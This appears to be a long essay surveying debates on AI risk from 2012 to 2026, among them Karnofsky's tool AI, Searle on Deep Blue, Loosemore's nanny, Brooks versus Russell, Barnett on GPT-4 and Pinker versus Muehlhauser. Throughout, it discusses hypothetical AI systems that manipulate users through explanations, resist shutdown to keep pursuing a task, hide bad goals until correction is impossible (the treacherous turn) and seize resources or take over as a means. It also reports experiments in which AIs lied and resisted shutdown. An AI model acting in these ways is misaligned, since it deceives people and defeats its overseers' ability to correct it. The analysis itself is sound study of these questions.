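Karnofsky had sketched his program in a few lines of code during a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Yudkowsky found that the sketch named four parts without explaining how they would work: understanding what the user wanted, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan among far too many to check, and explaining that plan. He used Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Anyone can work out where a given series of turns leads, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that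 solves every position in 20 or fewer. Researchers had to invent new methods and write new code. A machine that planned better than humanity would need to be able to do the same, so it would have to be much more than a bigger Google Maps.

A tool might start to manipulate people when it explains its recommendations. The full explanation for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of move sequences. A tool might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody would be able to confirm that it works by reading the sequence. Its makers would then want it to favor plans that people can understand, so it would have to predict how each explanation would affect the person reading it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that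 the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

That program chooses its answer by what the answer will cause. Karnofsky's tool need not work that way, as *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, shows with an example about paperclips. A program could search for the message that would lead to the most paperclips once somebody read it, and that message might well be a lie. Or it could search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody followed it. This second search does not reward deception, because it ranks a very productive plan that sounds too awful to adopt above a less productive one that sounds appealing. The user might still overlook something terrible in the plan, but the program would not have chosen the plan for how well it hid the problem.

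*Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, considers a tool that someone asks to prevent human suffering. The tool offers two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. People can easily reject the first. The harder cases are plans that look fine but happen to make people rely more on the tool. The tool's search could produce such plans even if the tool has no preference for being used.

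In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizing agent that Armstrong later used in his argument. If programmers could build a good approximation of AIXI, Karnofsky would have it calculate the best policy and print it using a fixed routine that pursues no goal. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

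Yudkowsky answered that nobody could read the policy. AIXI predicts only its own future sensory inputs, by combining the predictions of a huge number of programs. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as "giant moving paperclips", and people would not know which program used which representation. For the same reason, nobody knew how to make AIXI aim at anything in the outside world rather than at a pattern in its inputs. Karnofsky assumed that a fixed routine could turn a superhuman plan into something people understand, while Yudkowsky thought that finding such a routine was a large part of the problem.

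Yudkowsky also denied that most software works by making suggestions to people. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and trading programs buy and sell stocks within microseconds. People mainly notice the programs that need their approval, and engineers leave people out wherever asking them is more trouble than it is worth. This is a strong objection to the claim that we should expect tools by default, though it doesn't show that a powerful tool is impossible.

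### Bostrom on tools, and Karnofsky's later views

Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the suggestion that we build software that "simply does what it is programmed to do". He wrote that all software does this in a trivial sense, but that ordinary software very often fails to do what its programmers intended. He also expected a very powerful tool to search for solutions to the problems people gave it. The search might find a dangerous solution, or develop into something that plans like an agent, without the precautions people would take if they knew they were building one. He therefore suggested that an explicit agent could be more predictable and transparent than a tool. If designers kept its values separate from its beliefs, they could examine both and work out what it would tend to do.

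This reverses Karnofsky's advice, but it assumes that designers will know how to build a machine with such a tidy structure and that any powerful tool will search in a dangerous way. *Superintelligence 16* describes a program that takes a plan and states its main consequences. The program does a kind of search, because it picks one very apt description from a huge number of possible ones, but it selects for accuracy rather than for any effect on the world. The engineer Eric Drexler presented a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), separate AI services could do separate jobs, just as one program translates languages and another plays Go, and none would need drives of its own.

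Karnofsky moved much closer to the institute's view of the stakes. He went on to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He and his colleagues came to think that the arrival of advanced AI could determine the values of a far larger future civilization, and they based many of their decisions on this. He recalled that it felt unhealthy to make such a bet based on informal conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, because a skeptic had nothing to examine. He had made much the same complaint about the institute in 2012. So he and his colleagues started a project to write their reasoning down. By 2022 he was also arguing that developers who train AI by trial and error could produce systems with aims that nobody intended.

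### Searle on Deep Blue

The philosopher John Searle was best known for arguing that a computer can give all the right answers in Chinese without understanding a word of it. He reviewed *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi in "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books.

Searle argued that Deep Blue did not literally play chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of anything. When Kasparov plays, he is conscious that he is playing, that he has opened with a certain pawn and that a knight threatens his queen. Searle thought a superintelligent computer would likewise have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He agreed that consciousness doesn't matter if we only want a computer to fly airplanes or win at chess. But if we fear that a malicious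 superintelligence will destroy us, he argued, the malice has to be real, and real malice requires consciousness.

In his reply to a letter of complaint from Floridi in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that the information in a conscious mind exists regardless of what any observer thinks, whereas the information in a book or a computer depends on conscious people. If goals are like information in this respect, a computer's goals exist only in our description of it.

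Bostrom's argument does not require malice, and his pi machine has none. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) pointed out that Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote in the book, Bostrom says that, contrary to Searle, a machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seems irrelevant. Searle mentioned neither the definition nor the footnote.

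MIRI imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. This person would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player. The knight will make the same moves whether we call those outcomes Deep Blue's goals or describe its calculations without using the word. As a real case of harm without malice, MIRI cited the firm Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, made the same point more briefly, writing that the danger of AI is in its behavior, which is why Google worked so hard on the safety of its self-driving cars.

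Searle's own review supports this reply. He could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. So he accepted that machines without motives could be extremely deadly, and denied only that they would decide to kill on their own. Bostrom worried about a case in between, in which people program a machine to do something other than kill, and it kills them in the course of doing it.

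Deep Blue shows that a machine can steer toward an outcome without feeling anything, but it never tried to stop anyone from switching it off, because its search covered only chess positions. MIRI was asking readers to imagine a similar machine that could plan over arrangements of the physical world in general. Whether people will build such a planner is closer to Karnofsky's question. Searle's argument is relevant only if that kind of planning requires consciousness, which MIRI admitted it might. If it does, and if computers can never be conscious, then no computer will ever plan that well, and there would be much less to worry about. But Searle had already allowed that unconscious computers can fly airplanes and win at chess, and he gave no reason why their abilities should stop short of dangerous planning.

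A commenter in a later discussion of the review reached a similar verdict. Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, asked readers of an effective altruism forum whether Searle's arguments meant that many of them were wasting their time. The commenter answered that Searle's comparison of a spell-checking program with human thought does not rule out a computer that is motivated in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

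### Baumeister and Pagel on what evolution gave us

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Several, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, answered that such machines would have no reason to turn on us. Roy Baumeister and Mark Pagel based their argument on evolution.

In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), the social psychologist Baumeister argued that living things care what happens to them because life seeks to sustain itself. A computer did not evolve, so in his view it doesn't care about survival or anything else. He thought a computer could become a threat only if it acted against its user's wishes, which would take something like free will.

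Pagel (2015), an evolutionary biologist, wrote in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". He allowed that machines might become self-interested, and eventually as cruel as humans can be, if they had to compete for electricity or gasoline to survive and could change their own behavior.

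Omohundro's chess robot never evolved and has no fear of being switched off either, but it resists because it couldn't play chess while off. Baumeister and Pagel had noticed, as Bostrom also argued, that a mind can be intelligent without the motives evolution gave people. They took this as good news because evolution was the only source of self-preservation they knew of. Neither of them discussed a machine that protects itself for the sake of its task.

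### Senses of "want"

When we say a person wants a glass of water, we usually mean that they feel thirsty, that the thirst helps keep them alive, and that they will do what it takes to get water. These go together in people, but a machine could have one without the others. Searle denied that computers feel anything, and Baumeister and Pagel denied that computers have an urge to survive. The case for AI risk is compatible with both claims. It requires a machine that predicts the results of its actions, chooses those that lead toward some outcome, and keeps doing so when people get in the way. Karnofsky's objection matters most to this argument because he denied that a capable system has to work this way.

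Advocates can't avoid his objection by using a looser definition. A participant in the reading group said one could probably describe a nuclear explosion as having a goal. In this sense, Google Maps has the goal of putting the shortest route on the user's screen, but that goal involves almost nothing else in the world. If everything has goals in this sense, knowing that a system has one doesn't help us judge whether it is dangerous. Another participant said the danger that MIRI worried about comes from the adaptive strategies a system uses to reach its goals. A system that never plans around obstacles has no such strategies.

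Advocates did make themselves easier to misunderstand. Omohundro's paper has section headings stating that AIs will want to improve themselves and be rational. He defined "drive" technically, but the word still makes readers think of hunger and sex. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky complained that he was handicapped by having to describe AI in language people use for one another, as if there were a spirit in a box. He knew about the problem but could not avoid it without mathematics. Searle has less of an excuse, since he was reviewing a book that explicitly doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

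This way of talking also misled advocates. The intelligent people we meet almost always want something, so it feels natural to assume, without giving a reason, that an intelligent machine would too. Karnofsky found this inference in the institute's writings, and he could object to it without discussing consciousness.

### Bengio and LeCun in 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is now trying to build something like Karnofsky's tool. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) presents a research program called Scientist AI, which aims to train systems that predict what will happen without preferring any outcome, as the laws of physics do. The training data would use different notation for verified facts and unverified claims. This is supposed to let users ask what the system itself takes to be true rather than what a person would say.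 Bengio expects that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie.

Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Bengio argued at the summit that instructing AI systems to be helpful and harmless is not enough. He pointed to experiments in which they had lied and tried to resist shutdown. A Scientist AI's predictions would not depend on the consequences of making them, and people would decide how to use them. This addresses Yudkowsky's concern about the explaining step, where a program picks its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky had thought that ordinary software already avoids this problem, but Bengio holds that developers have to use a different kind of training to avoid it.

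Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, disagreed. He held that useful systems need objectives. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* reported him as saying in February 2026 that "we will have superintelligence, no doubt", though not through large language models. At Brown University in April 2026, he complained that the AI agents everybody was talking about have no concept of how their actions might affect the world. He would rather have machines that predict those effects and choose actions that meet an objective, within limits set by their designers. Choosing actions this way counts as wanting in the sense that the argument for AI risk requires. LeCun is not alarmed, because he thinks designers can choose the objectives and limits well, as he had argued in a debate in 2019.

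Bengio's system and LeCun's differ less than they seem to. Armstrong's argument about the oracle applies here too, since anyone with a good enough predictor could connect it to a simple program that acts on its answers. Bengio leaves that choice to people, but people take time to read predictions and decide, and Yudkowsky had observed in 2012 that engineers tend to leave people out when they slow things down too much.

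## Loosemore and Brooks on machines that misunderstand their instructions, 2013–2017

Karnofsky and Searle doubted that a capable machine must have goals. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, was willing to suppose that it would. He also took superintelligence seriously, and in 2012 he and Goertzel had published a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable. But he did not believe a popular story in which programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that a machine able to outwit humanity could not misunderstand its makers' intentions so badly.

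### Jars and smiley faces

Gary Marcus had told the story of the drip in The New Yorker in 2012. In a similar story from a MIRI FAQ, a superintelligence with the goal of maximizing human happiness finds it easier to rewire people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet MIRI called the machine superintelligent.

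In Yudkowsky's more technical example, programmers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then make its output the goal of an AI. The AI seems to work well during development. Once it is powerful enough to build things molecule by molecule, it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because the network counts each one as a smile. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticizing, replied in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. In an email exchange that June, *Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky said the problem applied generally to learning from labeled examples and rewards, the methods Hibbard wanted to use. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated that the problem was general.

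Hibbard's two conditions apply to different parts of the machine. The network that recognizes smiles learned a boundary from its training examples, and if none of them showed a molecule-sized face, nothing in its training ensured that it would classify such faces correctly. The planner could later learn everything about people and pictures without anyone changing that boundary. It would then correctly distinguish the tiny faces from people but keep making them because they score highly. Hibbard's objection does hold for a design in which the planner and the goal share one concept of a smile, since improving the planner's concept would improve the goal too, but Yudkowsky's example assumed that the two were separate.

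### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

In an earlier article Loosemore had made a broader version of Hibbard's point. He wrote that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also fail to understand that a million amps would fry its circuits, so it would never have become powerful. By 2014 he had a different argument, about consistency. It goes roughly like this:

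- The nanny is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
- Anything that intelligent knows that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short because its resources are limited.
- The programmers tell it that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error.
- It replies that it doesn't care, and goes ahead.
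- It therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible.

Loosemore called the assumption that a machine never second-guesses its conclusions the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought that no coherent system could tolerate the contradiction, and that a machine built this way would probably notice the problem and redesign itself to take more context into account, which would make it safe. In a longer version of the paper, posted in 2015, he added that a machine able to ignore something so obvious would have done the same throughout its development, and could hardly have become superintelligent.

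Loosemore traced the stories to a particular design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. In such a machine, each basic symbol stands for something definite in the world. The machine combines symbols into statements, attaches a degree of truth to each, and derives further statements by rule. Its goals are also statements. A separate mechanism breaks each goal into subgoals and scores every possible state of the world. It tries to make the score as high as possible, so one badly written goal can ruin everything the machine does.

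Loosemore preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many small active parts with no clear meaning of their own adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The system's motivation would work the same way, so a plan like the drip would conflict with thousands of constraints drawn from everything the system knew about people. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion human beings were general intelligences of the swarm kind. He admitted in 2015 that nobody had built an artificial one of the swarm kind either.

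Loosemore's argument goes wrong where the programmers object. He treated the drip plan as the nanny's conclusion about what they wanted, which any sensible machine would revise when they protested. In the advocates' version, the nanny concluded only that a drip would produce the most happiness, as its goal measures happiness, and the protest is no evidence against that. Bostrom's pi machine could likewise believe its builders when they said they had meant a different number, and doubt its own reasoning as much as Loosemore wanted, and still have no reason to switch to that number. The same objection applies to the redesign, because a nanny that worries about its fallibility has a reason to check whether the drip will work, but not to replace its measure of happiness with its makers'.

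Loosemore's argument is stronger if the nanny's goal is to carry out an instruction. "Make people happy" is vague, and a machine that had to work out what its makers meant by it would be uncertain of its interpretation. Their protest would then be very strong evidence that it had misread them, and ignoring it would be plainly stupid. The stories were rarely clear about which kind of machine was involved. "Programmed to maximize human happiness" could describe a machine that tries to follow a request or one that maximizes the output of a piece of code.

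Advocates also chose words that made the confusion worse. Loosemore's best evidence was a 2012 chapter in which Muehlhauser and Louie Helm compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". A reader could easily take this to mean that the genie cannot understand anything vaguer. But Loosemore misquoted people too. He wrote in 2015 that Omohundro was convinced every AI would turn into a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed", although the passage from Omohundro that he had quoted in 2014 begins with the words "Without special precautions".

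Loosemore expected critics to accuse him of winning by definition, as if he had said that no true superintelligence would drug people. He answered in a comment that the charge fails when there are substantive grounds for separating two categories. His grounds were the contradiction in the nanny's behavior, so this defense holds only if his argument about the contradiction does. Advocates often told critics that they were assuming machines would share human values, but Loosemore had deliberately avoided that assumption. He claimed only that the nanny was inconsistent by its own standards, and an answer to him needed to show why it wasn't.

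### The genie knows

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, came closest to giving that answer in a September 2013 essay responding to Loosemore's earlier article. Its title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. Bensinger imagined someone who wishes for a superintelligence to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie understood the wish better than the person did and had the power to grant it. It wasn't hostile, but nobody had made it care about what the person meant. Loosemore complained that Bensinger had attacked a claim that Loosemore never made.

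They were treating three questions as one: whether a machine understands what its makers intended, whether it acts on that understanding, and whether its makers know how to build one that does. Loosemore and Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers intended. Loosemore thought it would then act on that understanding or else contradict itself, while Bensinger thought it would act on it only if its makers had designed it to in advance.

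Unlike many advocates, Bensinger took seriously the suggestion that programmers could simply tell an AI to do what they mean. He answered that programmers have to write the code of an early, much weaker AI, which then improves itself. That early AI may not be able to understand an instruction to follow the true meaning of instructions, and by the time its successor can, the successor will already be pursuing whatever goal the programmers managed to write down. Bensinger suspected that teaching an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" was at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. He wrote that anyone who found the code to make an AI care about its makers' real intentions would have solved the whole problem of friendly AI.

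This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone will produce obedience. But as a reply to someone who proposes to build an obedient machine, it amounts to the claim that building one is the hard part. The reason he gave for that claim depends on a forecast that machines will learn to program other machines before they can understand ordinary requests.

### Checking with the programmers

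Loosemore proposed building understanding into the machine through what he called checking code, another part of its program that would compare its plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind "an extremely good idea" in 2011, but warned that it could also fail. If a machine were told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code, rewiring their brains might produce more satisfaction than any change to the code.

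Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. He thought Yudkowsky had secretly assumed that the machine would put efficiency above everything else. In 2015 he wrote that the fix was trivial because designers could rank efficiency far below its other priorities.

Yudkowsky described the programmers' satisfaction as a quantity to increase, which brain surgery does, while Loosemore described a rule that forbids the machine to act until they approve. A machine that follows this rule won't operate on anyone before getting approval, so Loosemore's objection succeeds against Yudkowsky's example. But somebody has to define what counts as acting and approval. If asking a question doesn't count as acting, the machine can choose whatever wording is most likely to get a yes. Yudkowsky had raised this kind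 of problem about Karnofsky's tool. "Trivial" is therefore much too strong, though Yudkowsky had not shown that the rule would fail.

Some advocates were working on the same idea as Loosemore. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Scientific American that a machine's purpose must be to maximize the realization of human values, and that it should have none of its own. Such a machine would have no fixed measure of happiness to protect, and it would treat its makers' objections as information about its goal, as Loosemore thought any intelligent machine would. Russell presented this as a design principle that engineers would have to adopt, and thought it would be far from easy.

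### Brooks and Russell

The roboticist Rodney Brooks began arguing with advocates in 2014, when he also joined a discussion of AI on the website Edge. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub, he wrote that a malevolent AI would need both an intent and an understanding of human goals, and that nobody knew how to give machines either. MIRI thought he had done an excellent job of dispelling myths about current AI but had stereotyped Bostrom as someone afraid of a robot uprising.

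In a September 2017 essay, Brooks (2017) treated misaligned values separately from machines that hate us. He quoted a proponent whom he left anonymous "as an act of generosity". The proponent wrote that a machine whose only goal is to maximize paper clips may invent incredible technologies as it converts the reachable universe into paper clips, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb". Brooks replied that no such program could ever exist in the real world. He argued that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it would also understand the problems it was causing them. He added that the idea of technology evolving this way was just plain dumb.

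The proponent had used "dumb" for decisions that are terrible by human standards but excellent for making paper clips. Goertzel had called the Mickey Mouse goal stupid in much the same way, and in that debate the advocate objected to the word. Brooks took "dumb" to mean a failure of understanding, so he thought the dumb decisions contradicted the incredible technologies. An advocate can accept his claim that the program would understand the problems it was causing. But his conclusion that such a program could not exist also depends on the claim that understanding those problems would make it stop, which he didn't argue for.

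Brooks accepted that a badly chosen goal can make software behave foolishly. His example was the advertisements for flights to a city that follow people around the web after they have bought a ticket there. He blamed poorly designed evaluation functions, the parts of the program that score each possible advertisement. He thought this showed that the software was not very capable, whereas advocates would say it showed what happens when a system pursues a score that leaves something out. The two sides disagreed about whether engineers could go on making this mistake as their systems became more powerful.

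Russell replied to Brooks in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He called Brooks's passage the most explicit critique of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and claimed that the behavior Brooks thought impossible was inevitable. He argued that if the best plan for achieving a machine's goals causes problems for people, those problems must involve things people value that the goals leave out. The machine may well be aware of the problems, but they are "none of its concern". He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

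Russell's reply addresses the missing step in Brooks's argument but misstates what Brooks said. Brooks had denied that the program could lack understanding. Russell replied that a program could "behave like this", but described one that understands and doesn't care. His word "inevitable" applies only to machines that pursue a fixed objective exactly as written. He called this design the standard model of AI and wanted engineers to abandon it, so he agreed with Brooks that they don't have to build such a machine.

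Russell also left out the first half of Brooks's reply, that we would never get to a situation in which the paper clip program could exist. Brooks was claiming that engineers would see a system do something foolish and fix it long before it could threaten anyone. Bostrom had already answered this with the treacherous turn, in which a machine hides its bad goal until correction is impossible, but Brooks didn't discuss it. Brooks was also unimpressed by calls for mathematical proofs that a machine's goals match ours, since teams of experts cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He wrote that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. But horses never learned to plan better than their owners, and an owner could always sell or shoot a dangerous one.

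### What GPT-4 changed

Nobody in these arguments had a machine that could discuss human intentions, but by 2023 millions of people did. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant by a request. Some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong to expect machines without common sense. MIRI's members replied that they had never expected this, and that the difficulty had always been making a machine care about human intentions.

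Matthew Barnett thought that both sides had the history partly wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he agreed that MIRI had never predicted a superintelligence unable to understand human values. But he argued that MIRI had described two other problems. The first was to specify human values in an explicit function that people could consult and that rated outcomes about as an ordinary person would. The second was to get an AI to maximize that function. A machine that understood our values would not solve the first problem if it lied or stayed silent about them. GPT-4 answers when asked, and its ratings are fairly good. Barnett concluded that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI's members should be somewhat more optimistic.

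In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky answered that he had not since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences. Having it in the machine's predictions, he said, helps about as much as smoother ball bearings would help in building a perpetual motion machine. He wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. Barnett replied that he had expressly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

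Much of this dispute was about *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, a man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome more likely. It doesn't take instructions in English, so he gives it a photo of his mother and has it favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

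The pump can't misunderstand the wish because it doesn't understand anything. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 pointing out that the example isn't about an AI and that the essay is about how complicated human values are. He is right, and critics who cite the essay as a failed prediction about common sense have misread it. Other early texts are just as clear. Bensinger's genie understands everything. MIRI's technical agenda, as Barnett quoted it, warned that it isn't enough for a system to be smart enough to figure out its intended goals. It compared such a system to people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and feel no worse about contraceptives.

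But "always in every instance" is an overstatement, because the older texts also support Barnett's narrower claim. The man with the pump easily gets it to pursue his wish, but he fails because he can't write down everything he cares about. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then named two pieces of critical work: designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's planning to the result.

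Bensinger's essay is even harder to reconcile with the claim that understanding was never at issue. He had no doubt that a superintelligence would understand us, but he worried that the early AI that people program would not. One MIRI writer acknowledged in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in general science, and called this an update to some of their models. GPT-4's skill with language removes one of Bensinger's reasons for thinking nobody could tell an early AI to do what people mean.

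People disagreed about how reassuring this should be. A commenter summed up Barnett's position as the discovery of a very short description of human values, a line of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. An opponent replied that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this brings a solution closer. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and follow its reasoning at every step.

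The smiley-face example raises a more serious doubt. If a powerful planner searched for whatever outcome GPT-4 rated highest, GPT-4 would play the same role as the network that recognized smiles. GPT-4 answers ordinary questions well, just as that network did well on ordinary photographs, but we can't tell from this how GPT-4 would rate the strange outcomes such a search would turn up. Barnett required only that the ratings be about as good as a person's, which seems a fair reading of the 2007 essay, where the man wants the pump to use his own judgments. But an ordinary person's judgment might also fail under that kind of search, in which case meeting Barnett's standard would not be enough for safety.

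Language models also bear on Loosemore's side of the argument, because they are neural networks, much closer to his swarm than to his logical machine. Developers can now use a model's own grasp of written principles to train its behavior, which resembles his checking code, and he was right that people could build something like it without appealing to a ghost in the machine. But GPT-4 came to follow instructions because OpenAI trained it further to do what people asked, not because it noticed a contradiction in its design. A network that has only learned to predict text may continue a request with more requests, however well it models the person who wrote it.

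## Pinker and his critics on intelligence and domination, 2014–2018

Loosemore and Brooks based their arguments on what a very intelligent machine would understand. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, started from the premise that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, and concluded that intelligent machines would have no wish to rule us. Advocates accepted the premise, which was close to Bostrom's view, but thought it made the danger worse.

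### The Edge discussion

In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier visited John Brockman, who ran the website Edge, and talked for an hour about reports that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were afraid of AI. Brockman posted the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) and invited comments of up to 500 words. Eighteen people responded, including Pinker, Brooks and Russell. Brockman named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then a few months old, as one reason the subject had come back.

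Lanier thought the idea of AI did more harm than any machine. He said people accept Netflix's recommendations as intelligent and don't notice how few films it has to recommend. He also said translation programs need new examples every day from millions of human translators, and that companies find it easier not to pay those translators when they present the program as a freestanding mind. He expected "mass incompetence" rather than a hostile computer network like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Bostrom could still be right even if all of this is true, because the underpayment of translators isn't evidence of what a superintelligent machine would do.

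Pinker's comment was about motives. Luke Muehlhauser quoted the main passage in his reply for MIRI, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why very intelligent robots would want to overthrow the people they work for, or kill anyone. He defined intelligence as skill at finding new means to a goal, and argued that the goal comes from somewhere else, so "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He acknowledged that history contains some despots and serial killers, but attributed them to natural selection, which shaped the brains of one species of primate.

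Muehlhauser was glad that Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, and agreed with him that expecting an AI to become a megalomaniac would be anthropomorphic. But he said that taking over the world would be useful for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. For example, a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would do best to turn everything it could reach into computers and to get rid of people, who might build nuclear bombs or rival AIs. He quoted Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

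Pinker and Muehlhauser had drawn different conclusions from the same observation. A machine built to calculate pi is given no goal of ruling people or of sparing them, so it won't seek power for its own sake, but it also won't hold back if people are in its way. What it does depends on whether controlling people would help it calculate pi. In his question, Pinker treated takeover as something a machine would have to want for its own sake. Although he had just defined intelligence as skill at finding means, he did not consider that a machine might seek takeover as a means to another goal.

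Russell added a comment titled "Of Myths and Moonshine" at the end of the discussion. Brooks had suggested that centuries can pass between the dismissal of a technology and the breakthrough that makes it possible. Russell replied that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. He granted that there were many bad arguments for worrying about AI, including those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil, but he thought many of the other commenters were answering those and ignoring the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. A capable system, he wrote, would want to go on existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task", a possibility Pinker's comment had left out.

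Russell also gave a mathematical reason for expecting harm. If a system chooses the values of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, suppose a machine runs a farm and has 100 units of river water to divide between the crops and the fish downstream. If its objective counts only the harvest, and each extra unit of water adds even a few grains, the best plan leaves the river dry, even though nothing in the objective favors harming fish. If the crops could not use the water, the machine would have no reason to take it, which is why Russell wrote "often". The danger arises when the objective omits something people care about and the machine can trade it for something the objective counts.

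### "Almost any possible goal function"

Muehlhauser's reply went further than Bostrom had. Bostrom had written that surviving and gathering resources would serve a "wide range" of final goals, but Muehlhauser called exterminating humanity "the most effective way to satisfy almost any possible goal function".

Goals that don't fit Muehlhauser's claim are easy to think of. A machine might aim to translate one page and then switch itself off, or to do nothing its operators would object to. MIRI itself hoped to write a goal that gives weight to people's lives, and killing everyone would satisfy such a goal poorly. Muehlhauser wrote "almost", so he could have answered that these goals are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. But Goertzel had objected to that kind of counting in 2010, and the fraction means little without an account of how engineers will arrive at a goal.

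In Muehlhauser's defense, he was talking about superhuman AI. Bostrom thought convergence weakens when an agent has strong rivals or no easy way to get resources, and a superhuman machine might face neither limit. That would make taking over easier, but not useful for every goal. Muehlhauser also referred readers to *Superintelligence* on machines that don't maximize anything, and he acknowledged in a note that an AI might let someone change its goals if it trusted them enough. To answer Pinker, he needed only the weaker claim that many goals engineers might write down would give a powerful machine a reason to take control.

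### Table saws

In January 2015 Edge published Pinker's answer to its question about machines that think. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) repeats the passage about alpha males nearly word for word and doesn't respond to Muehlhauser. The rest of the essay contains a different and better defense.

Pinker first conceded that a computer could have motives, which Searle had denied. He described motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", which a machine can certainly have. He also accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but he doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because nobody would have the economic motive to keep at it long enough. He argued that inventing the car did not require duplicating the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics need not know how to attract a mate.

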